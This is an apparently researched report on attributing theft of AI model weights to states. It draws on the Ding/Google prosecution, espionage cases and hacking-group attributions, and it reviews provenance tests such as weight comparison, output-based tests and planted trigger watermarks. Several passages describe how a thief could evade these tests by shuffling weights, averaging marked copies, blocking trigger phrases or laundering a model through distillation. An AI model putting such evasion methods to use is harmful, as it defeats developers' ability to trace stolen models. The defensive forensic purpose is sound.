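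Investigators then solved the case quickly because Google's logs still covered Ding's first uploads, which were 19 months old. If Google had kept logs for only 180 days, they would have shown the 66 recent files but none of the uploads from 2022 and early 2023. Google's records also showed that Ding deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop the morning after the tip, when his network access was already suspended.

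Google called the FBI on 5 January 2024, two days before Ding was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Agents searched his home the next morning and a week later obtained the contents of his personal accounts, which still held the files. They also questioned him without reading him his rights, when he could reasonably believe he was not free to leave, so the judge excluded the interview from the trial. Investigators could still have used his answers as leads. This is one way intelligence investigators can learn more than prosecutors can present in court.

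The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that Google detected the exfiltration, although The Wire China's account suggests that the company's monitoring deserves little credit. Google detected the last 66 files, but it learned about the rest because Ding had advertised his company in public. An insider who quietly handed the files to an intelligence officer would have given nobody a reason to alert Google.

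### From the verdict to the acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the charges to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret. Theft of trade secrets requires intent to benefit someone other than the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls.

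A conviction for economic espionage does not show that a state directed the theft, because the law does not require that a government asked for it. Someone who steals a file hoping to please a government could be guilty even if that government has never heard of him. Ding argued before the trial that the law should require a government request, and Chhabria disagreed, according to Courthouse News. An appeals court reached the same conclusion as Chhabria in another engineer's case, according to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng*.

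On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official said Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government". That claim went further than the charges, which concerned whom Ding meant to benefit, not whether anyone had sent him.

The prosecutors' evidence of a link to the state came mostly from the autumn of 2023. Ding discussed an investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai. His slides listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a government think tank as prospective customers. He also applied to a government programme that recruits skilled people from abroad, writing in his application that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard.

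Chhabria's main objection was to the order of events:

| Period | What Ding did with the files | Evidence of whom he meant to benefit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to spring 2023 | Uploaded them to a personal account | Himself, Rongshu and later Zhisuan |
| September to November 2023 | Nothing that prosecutors relied on | State-owned companies and government bodies, as partners or customers |
| December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer | The same, but he had already stolen the files |

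At a hearing in May, prosecutors argued that Ding's actions in November showed what he had been planning all along. One of them said it would be "remarkable" to find that no reasonable juror could think he already had the plan in mind months earlier. Chhabria called this "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

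The prosecutors also argued that the downloads in December were a further theft, committed when Ding was certainly courting the Chinese state. Chhabria replied that Ding did not steal the files again by moving them to another device. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes a second hearing in June, where Chhabria added that prosecutors had never told the jury that the downloads were a theft. One prosecutor answered that the uploads and downloads were "different means of committing the same crime", with the same secrets and the same goal.

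On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. His order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), cited "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding had intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. By late 2023, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to the extract from the decision in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

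The argument about timing is strong, because the offense depends on what the thief intended at the time of the theft. The distinction between benefiting a government and making money from it seems more open to dispute, because a government that buys a supercomputer built from stolen designs gains something even if it pays full price. But prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had passed the files to anyone, or even opened them after uploading them, so any benefit was still hypothetical.

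The ruling means that the evidence at trial could not establish Ding's intention beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than an intelligence agency needs to judge something "likely". It does not show that China's government had nothing to do with the case. An analyst could reasonably have written that Ding probably hoped by late 2023 to work with Chinese state bodies, but would have had almost no evidence that one of them had directed him.

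An inquiry into stolen weights could easily face the same difficulty. Suppose an engineer copies a model in March, starts a company in June and offers the model to a ministry in October. The ministry may end up with the weights, but the engineer did not steal them on its orders and may not have been thinking of it at the time. To show state direction, investigators would need evidence of contact before March, such as messages, payments or a meeting with an intelligence officer. They should therefore look for an insider's foreign contacts in the months or years before the copying as well as after it.

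### The sentence and the sanctions

*Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Chhabria also ordered Ding to pay Google nearly $190,000 and fined him. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

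Each theft count carried up to ten years. MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the defence had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. An insider who copied weights could make the same argument, since the developer would still have its model. The engineer Chenguang Gong received 46 months for one count of theft, the U.S. Department of Justice announced, but his files concerned detecting nuclear missiles.

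MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October that Ding is appealing against his conviction. Prosecutors can appeal against this kind of acquittal, which follows a jury's guilty verdict, because the verdict could be restored without a second trial. The Next Web notes that the standard is demanding.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding. According to VOA's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), these were Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two of its investment funds, and a company that one of the funds owned. The sanctions forbid Americans to invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

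The United States used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which applies to foreigners who take part in, support or benefit from a significant theft of American trade secrets. The Act does not require a link to a foreign government, which the United States had failed to prove in court. After the acquittal, it could therefore still punish Chinese companies for the theft without a finding that the Chinese state was responsible.

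MiraclePlus is the most debatable name on the list. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding deceived it, partly by setting up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president, who then appeared to recommend him. But MiraclePlus itself published a summary of a presentation in which Ding openly offered to reproduce Google's platform. MiraclePlus may have been deceived about his references and still had good reason to ask where his technology came from.

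### Starting from the intelligence officer

There was much better evidence of a state link in the case of Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who recruited experts from foreign aviation companies under a false name. In 2017 he arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. The FBI learned of the trip, and the engineer agreed to cooperate. While the FBI watched, Xu asked the engineer for technical details and then for a list of the files on his work laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu in 2018 when he came to meet the engineer, and Belgium extradited him to the United States for trial.

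Xu had also backed up his phone to an online account that the FBI could search with a warrant. The backup contained notes about his work and recordings of conversations, which helped show who employed him and how he operated. A jury convicted him of conspiracy and attempted economic espionage in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. Xu was a government officer and asked for the files before he received them, so nobody had to infer a government's wishes from an engineer's business plans.

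The FBI could collect this evidence because it discovered the approach while it was still under way. In Ding's case, the FBI arrived after he had finished copying. An AI developer is most likely to get evidence like that in Xu's case if an employee who receives a suspicious invitation reports it early, which is another reason not to treat employees with foreign ties as suspects.

Prosecutors can fail to convict a suspect even when a state openly owns it. In 2018 they charged Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned chipmaker, over the theft of memory-chip designs from the American company Micron. In 2024, after a trial without a jury, a judge acquitted it of both economic espionage and conspiring to steal trade secrets. Her one-page order gave no substantive reasons, according to the Daily Journal. The conspiracy charge did not require a link to a government, so the acquittal on that charge means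 prosecutors had not proved the company's part in the theft.

Another such case ended without a trial verdict on the main question. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after 15 years, the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, and gave up the right to bring them again.

The Williams case differed because a broker stood between the insider and any government. Investigators could trace the exploits to the broker, which advertised that it sold to the Russian government among others. That makes it plausible that Russia obtained them but does not show that Russia ordered the theft. If stolen weights went through a broker, investigators would have the same gap in their evidence and would need the broker's sales records to close it.

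### The Shadow Brokers

Sometimes investigators cannot even tell whether there was an insider. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools and offered to auction more. In April 2017 it released EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. Within weeks, other attackers had built it into WannaCry, malware that disabled computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. No government has officially named the people behind the Shadow Brokers.

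The public learned of the NSA's loss from the thieves. This theft resembles a theft of model weights more closely than Ding's does, because anyone who had the stolen files could use them and the NSA could not get them back.

The Shadow Brokers could plausibly have obtained the NSA's tools by at least three routes. An insider could have taken them. Investigators found that Harold Martin, a contractor, and Nghia Pho, an employee, had each taken large amounts of secret NSA material home. Both went to prison for keeping the material, but prosecutors did not charge either with supplying the Shadow Brokers. A foreign intelligence service could have taken the files from such a person's home computer without the person knowing. Or an NSA operator could have left the tools on a server used in an attack, where somebody else found them.

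Many outside experts suspected Russia, largely because the first release came soon after the United States began blaming Russia for hacking the Democratic Party. The timing is evidence of motive, but it does not identify the route, because a Russian service could have used any of the three.

In 2019, the security firm Symantec found that a Chinese hacking group had used versions of some of the NSA's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack. If so, two parties had obtained the same capability separately, and finding one would not have explained how the other got it.

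Nobody could realistically reconstruct an exact copy of a model's weights by observing the model, but other ambiguities would remain. An investigator who finds that an employee took a model home has found a security breach and a possible source, but still has to show that the copy in foreign hands came from that employee. Dates inside stolen files can help show when they were taken. The newest files in the Shadow Brokers' first release were about three years old, which pointed to people and machines with access in 2013 and made a theft in 2016 less likely. The version of a stolen model could similarly help show when it was copied.

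## Recognising stolen weights in another organisation's model

To learn which version of a model a thief copied, investigators need some access to the thief's copy. They may get this access if the thief publishes the model, sells access to it, or posts text it generated. They can then run a provenance test, a statistical test of whether one model derives from another's weights.

If the thief publishes the file unchanged, the developer can compare the two files number by number. But a thief has good reasons to change the file. The thief may compress the model, train it further for new uses, or merge it with another model by averaging their weights, which can add new abilities. All three changes also make it harder to tell where the model came from.

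### Comparing the two files

Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before they train it, and training never completely erases the influence of those starting values. So two developers who use the same design and data still end up with different weights.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this fact. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small units in an arbitrary order. A developer could swap two of them, along with all their connections, and the model would give the same answers. The test works like this:

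1. Take the weights attached to each unit in the same layer of both models.
2. Pair each unit in one model with its closest match in the other, using every unit once.
3. Check how often the paired units sit in the same position in both models.
4. Calculate a p-value, the probability of at least this much agreement if the two models had started from separate random numbers, and combine the p-values from all layers.

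If a layer had only ten units, two unrelated models would produce a perfectly ordered pairing once in 3.6 million attempts. Each layer of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 14,336 units.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on every pair among 21 models of the same design. It reliably separated the 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones. One of the related models had received further training equal to 37.5% of its parent's original training. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no link between them.

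A thief can defeat this version with almost no effort by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that uses two sets of weights, which a thief must shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. It matches units between the two models using each set separately, then checks whether the two matchings agree. This version has no mathematically guaranteed error rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread evenly, as p-values should be. It still recognised a model after the researchers replaced any one of the 32 sections it examines with a newly trained one.

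Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compared five methods on one benchmark. They set each method's threshold so that it wrongly matched 1% of unrelated models:

| Method | Related models found |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 37.4% |
| REEF | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.2% |
| MDIR (their own) | 100% |

An error rate of 1% is too high for the test to be the only basis for accusing a state. A perfect benchmark score is also weak evidence that a method would catch a thief who knows how it works, and Zhang and Goldstein accept that some ways of rearranging the weights might evade their method.

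Model weights seem to remain recognisable after compression or merging. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that compares models by reading a small sample of each file. A copy of one model compressed to less than a third of its size scored 0.998 for similarity to the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. For one merged model, the tool recovered the proportions of the mixture to within 0.011. These results may not hold for a thief who compresses a model sixteenfold to shorten the transfer, because that would distort the weights much more.

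The tool also found all 13 true parents in a set of 15 public models, with no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still make no errors on 107 of them about one time in twenty.

Heavy further training is a bigger problem for some methods than for others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports clear drops in two weight-based similarity scores for some fine-tuned models, though the score from its own proposed method stayed close to 1 for all of them.

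### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI published a paper claiming that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model by Alibaba. The paper accused Huawei of unacknowledged copying. Nobody alleged a break-in, because Alibaba had released Qwen openly.

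In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) measured how widely the weights vary in four matrices of each layer, which gave four curves per model running from the first layer to the last. They rescaled the curves to compare only their shapes, then calculated how closely different models' curves correlated. Huawei's Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, whereas most pairs among the twelve models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen2.5-14B, meaning it had copied the model's weights into a larger design and continued the training. The curves also stayed similar in a documented case of upcycling within the Qwen family.

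The next day, Huawei denied copying Alibaba's Qwen and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend chips (The Decoder, *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*). The accusers had also found a Qwen copyright notice in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that using open-source code was standard practice and that it labelled such code properly (Zhang, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's Qwen*). This is a fair answer, because borrowed code does not show that the weights were borrowed too.

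Some commentators on Chinese forums objected that the spread of the weight values was not enough to show that two models were related. The measure does discard a lot of information, because it reduces a matrix of millions of numbers to one. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, where a shared training recipe may explain some of the similarity. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, which is too few to show that a chance resemblance this close is much rarer than one in 65.

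The method, which Zhang and Goldstein call PDF, later did better than its critics might have expected, finding 99.2% of related models at a 1% error rate. The published result was therefore a good reason to suspect a connection but a weak basis for calling it proven. A test that pairs individual units would have been more convincing, and it was possible because both files were public.

The claim was also harder to trust because the accusers were anonymous and their analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, where they had posted it. Bin Adil and Aamir observe that no neutral party could rerun the analysis while the international press was covering the dispute. A developer that expects to accuse a government could have an independent laboratory rerun its analysis first. It might not have to hand over its weights, because tools like modelDNA compare small fingerprint files.

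### Testing a model through its answers

If a rival sells access to a model without publishing it, investigators can examine only the model's answers. Checking whether two models answer alike is unreliable, because developers train on much of the same text. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 2's outputs differed more from those of CodeLlama, which Meta built from it, than from those of two models that shared none of its weights.

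Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use a subtler trace. A model remembers the texts it saw late in training slightly better than the early ones. Since developers usually shuffle their training texts at random, only a model connected to that particular training run should show traces of the order. To run the test, the developer:

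1. picks a random sample of its training texts and looks up when the model saw each one;
2. measures how probable the suspect model finds each text;
3. adjusts for how predictable the text is to an unrelated model;
4. checks whether the suspect model finds the later texts more probable.

An unrelated model could pass only by chance, even if it had trained on the same texts, so the developer can calculate the risk of a false match. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. All but six had p-values of at most one in 100 million. In the three weakest cases, the fine-tuning that helped the model evade the test also badly damaged its ability to predict text.

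The drawback is the number of questions. The correlation between memory and order is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and the number of texts needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation. To reach a p-value of one in 100 million, a developer needs roughly (5.6/r)² texts, where r is the correlation. The last column counts tokens (words or pieces of words), at 64 per text:

| Correlation | Texts needed | Tokens |
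|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3,100 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 310,000 | 20 million |
| 0.001 | 31 million | 2 billion |

A company that had stolen a model would probably notice a customer sending it billions of tokens. Sending them would also reveal the developer's training data to the suspected thief.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs far fewer prompts and no training records. The test sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, then compares the first token of each answer. It reports a match only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than with every control. In trials on more than 600 public models of up to 4 billion parameters, 90 to 95% of the matches were correct, and the test found 80 to 90% of the derived models.

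Asking more questions found more of the derived models but also produced more false matches, because the test began to detect real similarities unrelated to descent. The controls mattered even more than the number of questions. With only four controls picked at random, fewer than 10% of the matches were correct on the more varied of the two benchmarks. The only good controls for a frontier model are other frontier models, and there are few of them.

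Nikolić and colleagues also assume that nobody is trying to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer method that needs only text replies from the suspect model, makes the same assumption. But a thief who expects a test could filter the questions or alter the answers.

*Forty Questions* (2026) compares models by their one-word answers and finds that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B are each other's closest match. The paper warns that this does not prove that either model derives from the other. Writer's service also bills 243 tokens for a one-line question, which suggests that it may add hidden text that affects the answers.

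### False matches in a wide search

Error rates matter more when investigators test many models. If a test wrongly matches one unrelated model in a thousand, and a developer runs it on 200 unrelated models, the probability of at least one false match is about 18%.

How much a match means depends on why investigators tested that model. Suppose the test also finds 90% of models that really are derived. In one case, other evidence had already given a particular model a 50% chance of being derived. In the other, investigators had no particular suspect and believed there was a 10% chance that one of the 200 was derived:

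| Why they tested the model | Probability before the match | Probability after the match |
|---|---|---|
| Other evidence pointed to it | 50% | 99.9% |
| It was one of 200 | 0.05% | 31% |

A match from the wide search is therefore more likely to be false than true. The developer can check it with a different kind of test, preferably a comparison of the weights. A second test of the models' answers would help less, because similar training data could cause a false match in both tests.

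With an error rate of one in 100 million, the probability that a match in the wide search reflects a real connection between the models rises above 99.99%. A tiny p-value makes coincidence very unlikely, but the connection could still be innocent, for example if both developers started from the same public model.

### Secret triggers and marked copies

A developer can also prepare evidence before any theft by planting a watermark, a hidden mark in a model or in one copy of it. To plant one kind, called a secret trigger, the developer trains the model to give a particular odd answer to a phrase nobody else would type. The developer can later try the phrase on a suspect model.

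Several triggers together can give very strong evidence. If a developer plants ten triggers and an unrelated model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected answer to each, the probability that it gets three or more right is about one in eight million. The evidence would therefore still be strong if further training had erased seven of the ten.

Some triggers are much easier to erase than others. *KinGuard* (2026) tested two older schemes. Fine-tuning marked models on ordinary instruction data completely erased one scheme's mark and made the other's unreliable, and merging a marked model with another model quickly erased both. The paper's own marks still worked nearly 100% of the time after merging.

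*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) spreads a coded message over many of the model's answers and adds error correction, so the developer can still read it if some answers change. Nearly all of the coded message survived fine-tuning, and 97 to 100% survived compression to four bits per weight. The inventors of these schemes ran the tests themselves, and a state with the weights and a good research team could try harder than they did to find and remove the marks.

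Such a code can also distinguish copies. Ten bits are enough for 1,024 copies, so a developer could give a different code to each cloud partner, backup and research team, and record which copy went where. If a stolen model surfaces, its code shows which copy the thief took. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) describes a way to generate marks on demand, which could let developers do this with fewer resources. A thief with two copies could average them to blur the codes. A code can also identify only where the stolen copy was kept, since the recipient may have been robbed too.

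A developer needs to be able to prove that it chose the triggers in advance, for example by leaving a sealed list with a neutral party before releasing the model. Otherwise a critic could say that the developer searched the suspect model for odd answers and then claimed to have planted them. The developer should also use the triggers sparingly, because the suspect model's operator can see the phrases and block them.

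Rare training data can work as an accidental trigger. In 2024 people suspected that a model called Llama3-V was a copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Zhang and Goldstein recount that investigators tested Llama3-V on rare ancient Chinese inscriptions, whose modern equivalents it would have been unlikely to produce unless it was a copy. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the copying as well documented.

### The miqu leak

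In January 2024 someone posted a model called miqu-1-70b on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Users noticed how capable it was and speculated about its origin. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, then confirmed it was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and described the leaked copy as compressed and watermarked, according to Dataconomy (2024).

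Mensch did not say that Mistral had found the employee through the watermark. If each customer's copy had its own mark, Mistral could have used it to identify the customer, but finding the employee would still have required a confession or the customer's own records.

Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, as The Decoder reported, and Zhu and colleagues later confirmed the link from the weights. Their test could not have shown that the model was Mistral's, because anyone could build on Llama 2. Even a match with Mistral's own file would have needed careful interpretation, because the test does not distinguish a model built from another from two models built separately on Llama 2. A frontier developer that trains its model from scratch avoids this problem, since no unrelated organisation should have a model with the same ancestor.

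### Distilled or stolen?

Distillation, which American developers have accused Chinese firms of using, can also make a rival's model resemble the original. The tests respond to it differently:

| Test | Stolen weights | Distilled from the developer's answers | Trained separately on similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Match | No match | No match |
| Similarity of answers | Match | Possible match | Possible match |
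| Order of training texts | Match | Uncertain | No match |
| Secret triggers | Match, unless erased | Probably no match | No match |

Comparing the weights is the clearest test. A distilled model normally starts from its own random numbers or from a third model's weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent of the model whose answers it learned from.

The training-order test is less clear because it can show only that the suspect model is not independent of the developer's training run. A distilled model is also not independent, since it learned from answers that the run helped to shape. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested fine-tuned and averaged models, so it remains unclear how much of the signal would survive distillation.

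A secret trigger should rarely pass to a distilled model, because the distiller would have to type the secret phrase and train on the answer. Watermarks that alter the style of all the model's text may pass more easily. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which models learned to produce watermarked text themselves, so finding such a mark in a rival's output does not prove that anyone took the weights.

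Comparing weights and comparing answers can link the same model to different sources, and both results can be correct. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made smaller versions of its R1 model by training existing Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. Comparing weights would link these smaller models to Qwen or Llama, while comparing answers might link them to R1. *TokenPrint* (2026) puts these models in separate groups for this reason.

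A thief could also hide a theft through distillation, by running the stolen model privately, training a new model on its answers, and publishing only the new one. Comparing weights would then not reveal the theft. The developer could still check its customer records for signs of distillation through its public service, which takes a very large number of requests. If a rival's model closely resembles the developer's and the records show no such traffic, theft becomes more likely. But the rival might have spread its requests over many accounts or bought the answers from somebody else.

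### From possession to the thief

Even a perfect match shows that an organisation has the weights or a model made from them, but not how it got them. If the file has leaked publicly, as miqu did, the organisation may have downloaded it.

The timing of a model's release can narrow down where its weights came from. If a state-owned company offers a derived model months before any public leak, it must have had a private source. The version may also help, if the stolen copy matches a training checkpoint that only a few machines held. But related versions can be hard to tell apart once a thief has trained the model further. For example, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports a tie when a fine-tuned model matches two closely related versions of Mistral-7B.

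A state that wants the model for intelligence work or weapons research has little reason to let outsiders use it. If it runs the weights only on a closed network, the developer cannot compare them with its own or query the model. Discovering the model there would probably require secret intelligence sources.

Text could still leave such a network, for example if the state used the model to write propaganda. Kuditipudi and colleagues devised a test that needs only text from the suspect model. The developer repeats the last part of training several times with the data in a different order, then checks whether the suspicious text is more probable under the original model than under the new versions. With a model of 7 billion parameters and 640 tokens of text, they got a typical p-value of about 0.001. In experiments with much smaller models, the test stopped working once the suspect had fine-tuned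 its copy on even 1% as much data as the original training used. For a frontier model, repeating even the last 1% of training would be expensive, so a developer would need a good reason to suspect particular texts.

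## From hacking group to government, and how long it takes

Investigators often need secret intelligence to connect a hacking group to a government as well. The traces in a developer's network may lead to a known group, but they seldom show who pays its members or approves their targets. The best evidence of that is usually in the attackers' own offices, messages and bank accounts.

### Evidence from the attackers' side

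In January 2018, the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Dutch intelligence officers had broken into the network of Cozy Bear, the Russian group also known as APT29, in the summer of 2014. The group worked in a university building near Moscow's Red Square. The Dutch also took over a security camera in the corridor outside its room, so they could photograph everyone who went in and compare the faces with those of known Russian spies. They concluded that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, ran the group, which no victim's logs could have shown. The access reportedly lasted at most two and a half years, so investigators had to link later intrusions to the group by other means.

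Access to an attacker's network can also make an attribution much faster. The *New York Times* reported in 2015 that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks since 2010. This access helped convince President Obama that North Korea had attacked the film company Sony Pictures. The FBI announced that North Korea was responsible 25 days after the attack became public.

Intercepted messages and human sources can provide evidence of state direction, which technical traces almost never do. American media reported in 2019 that a CIA source in the Kremlin had helped establish that President Putin personally ordered Russia's interference in the 2016 election. Such intelligence may let investigators attribute a theft to a state without first identifying the hacking group. If an intercept records two officers discussing the model they have just copied, it matters less whether their servers match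 those used in an earlier intrusion.

Human sources can also be unreliable. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), officials said that intelligence agencies had only low to moderate confidence that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on American troops, partly because the judgement relied on what detainees had said. Detainees may want to please an interrogator or may be repeating a rumour.

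Outsiders can rarely check intercepts or human sources. Leaked files, contracts and payment records are easier to check, and they have provided much of the public evidence about Chinese hacking companies.

### Contractors with several clients

In February 2024 someone posted more than 500 internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese security company, on the code-sharing site GitHub. The files, which included contracts, product brochures and staff chats, showed that the company hacked for China's Ministry of State Security, its Ministry of Public Security (the police) and its army.

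A year later the Justice Department (2025) announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including i-Soon employees and two police officers. According to the indictment, the two ministries used a large network of private companies in a way that obscured their involvement. Prosecutors said i-Soon carried out some intrusions at a ministry's request and others on its own initiative, and that it tried to sell the data from the latter to at least 43 bureaus of the two ministries.

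If such a contractor supplied stolen weights to a ministry, a contract signed before the theft would be much better evidence of state direction than an invoice sent afterwards.

*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory released in August by the FBI, the NSA and a US military cyber unit, attributes the hacking group QTFY to another such company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology, founded in 2018. The company did business with two units of the Ministry of State Security and with larger private companies. Its hackers included former soldiers who used their contacts to win contracts and subcontracts. They also bought and sold exploits and access to victims' networks through freelance brokers.

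The clients had other suppliers too. One of the two ministry units had signed two contracts with i-Soon in 2019, and the other had done business with a company associated with Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group known for breaking into telephone networks. Knowing either the ministry unit or the contractor behind a theft would therefore not be enough to identify the other.

QTFY also ran QTRouter, a relay network of hijacked devices and rented servers. The FBI found signs that QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel in four parts of the country had used it. Greig (2026), in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve*, adds that QTFY had customers outside the Chinese government. An intrusion through QTRouter could therefore have come from the company, a government officer or a private customer. The advisory's timeline of QTFY's activity lists dates, targets and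 the software flaws used, but doesn't name a client for any intrusion.

The Bureau, a Canadian news site, describes the evidence in the FBI's sworn statement to the court. The FBI relied on payments from the Ministry of State Security to the company to infer that it hacked for the Chinese state. Most of the other evidence came from the records of American companies. The investigation began in August 2019, after two failed attempts to break into a NASA server. Subscriber records tied the attacking address to a man in Changsha and two Gmail accounts, and search warrants to Google uncovered five connected accounts. Someone had used PayPal and a Chinese bank card to pay $85.70 for one of the group's domains, from an address in Jiangsu province. In September 2024, hackers broke into three national laboratories from an address that one of the group's domains pointed to a month later.

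An AI developer could not have collected most of these records, because it has no power to search other companies' customer accounts. The FBI had that power, and the announcement still came seven years after the attempts on NASA.

The announcement also contained a mistake. The Justice Department's press release listed the US Senate, the Federal Reserve and NASA among QTFY's victims. Two days later, the department corrected the release to say that the group had targeted all the agencies but broken into only some (Vicens and Satter, 2026, *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*). The attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already fixed the flaw.

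American officials don't use consistent terms for these arrangements. The Justice Department called QTFY "state-sponsored", while the NSA (2026) called it "China-linked" on the same day. In 2024 the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* described state-sponsored hackers "working for" Integrity Technology Group, the company behind the Raptor Train relay network. In October 2026 the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* described "government-linked" hackers "enabled by" the same company. "Working for" would suggest that the company chose the hackers' targets, while "enabled by" could mean that it only supplied tools and may not have known how they were used.

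An invented example shows how quickly certainty falls along this chain. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a certain contractor copied a developer's weights. Leaked records suggest that 70% of its work goes to State A's security ministry, 20% to State A's army and 10% to private customers. They also suggest that the ministry orders half of what it receives in advance and buys the rest after the theft. The last column gives the term that American intelligence analysts would use for each probability:

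| Claim | Calculation | Probability | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor copied the weights | | 90% | very likely |
| It supplied them to some part of State A | 0.9 × 0.9 | 81% | very likely |
| It supplied them to the ministry | 0.9 × 0.7 | 63% | likely |
| The ministry ordered the theft in advance | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 32% | unlikely |

The weights very likely reached State A, but its ministry probably did not direct the theft. The contractor's usual mix of clients is only a starting point for judging who directed it, because a frontier model is an unusual thing to steal. Investigators should give more weight to any evidence about this particular theft.

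### SolarWinds

In the SolarWinds case, a government named an intelligence agency after an intrusion that left analysts very little to match. SolarWinds is an American company whose Orion software helps organisations manage their networks. According to ITPro's *SolarWinds hackers first breached systems in September 2019*, SolarWinds' chief executive dated the earliest suspicious activity to 4 September 2019. The company later said it had not determined exactly when the intruders got in.

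The intruders first tested whether they could insert code into Orion unnoticed. They added a back door in February 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in updates starting in March. About 18,000 customers were affected, but the intruders exploited only a small fraction of them, including nine federal agencies.

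FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, discovered the SolarWinds operation because the intruders stole from it too. It announced on 8 December 2020 that a state had hacked it (Williams, 2020, *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack*). Its staff had reportedly noticed that somebody had registered a second phone to confirm an employee's logins. They traced the intrusion to Orion and published their findings on 13 December, 15 months after the first known activity at SolarWinds.

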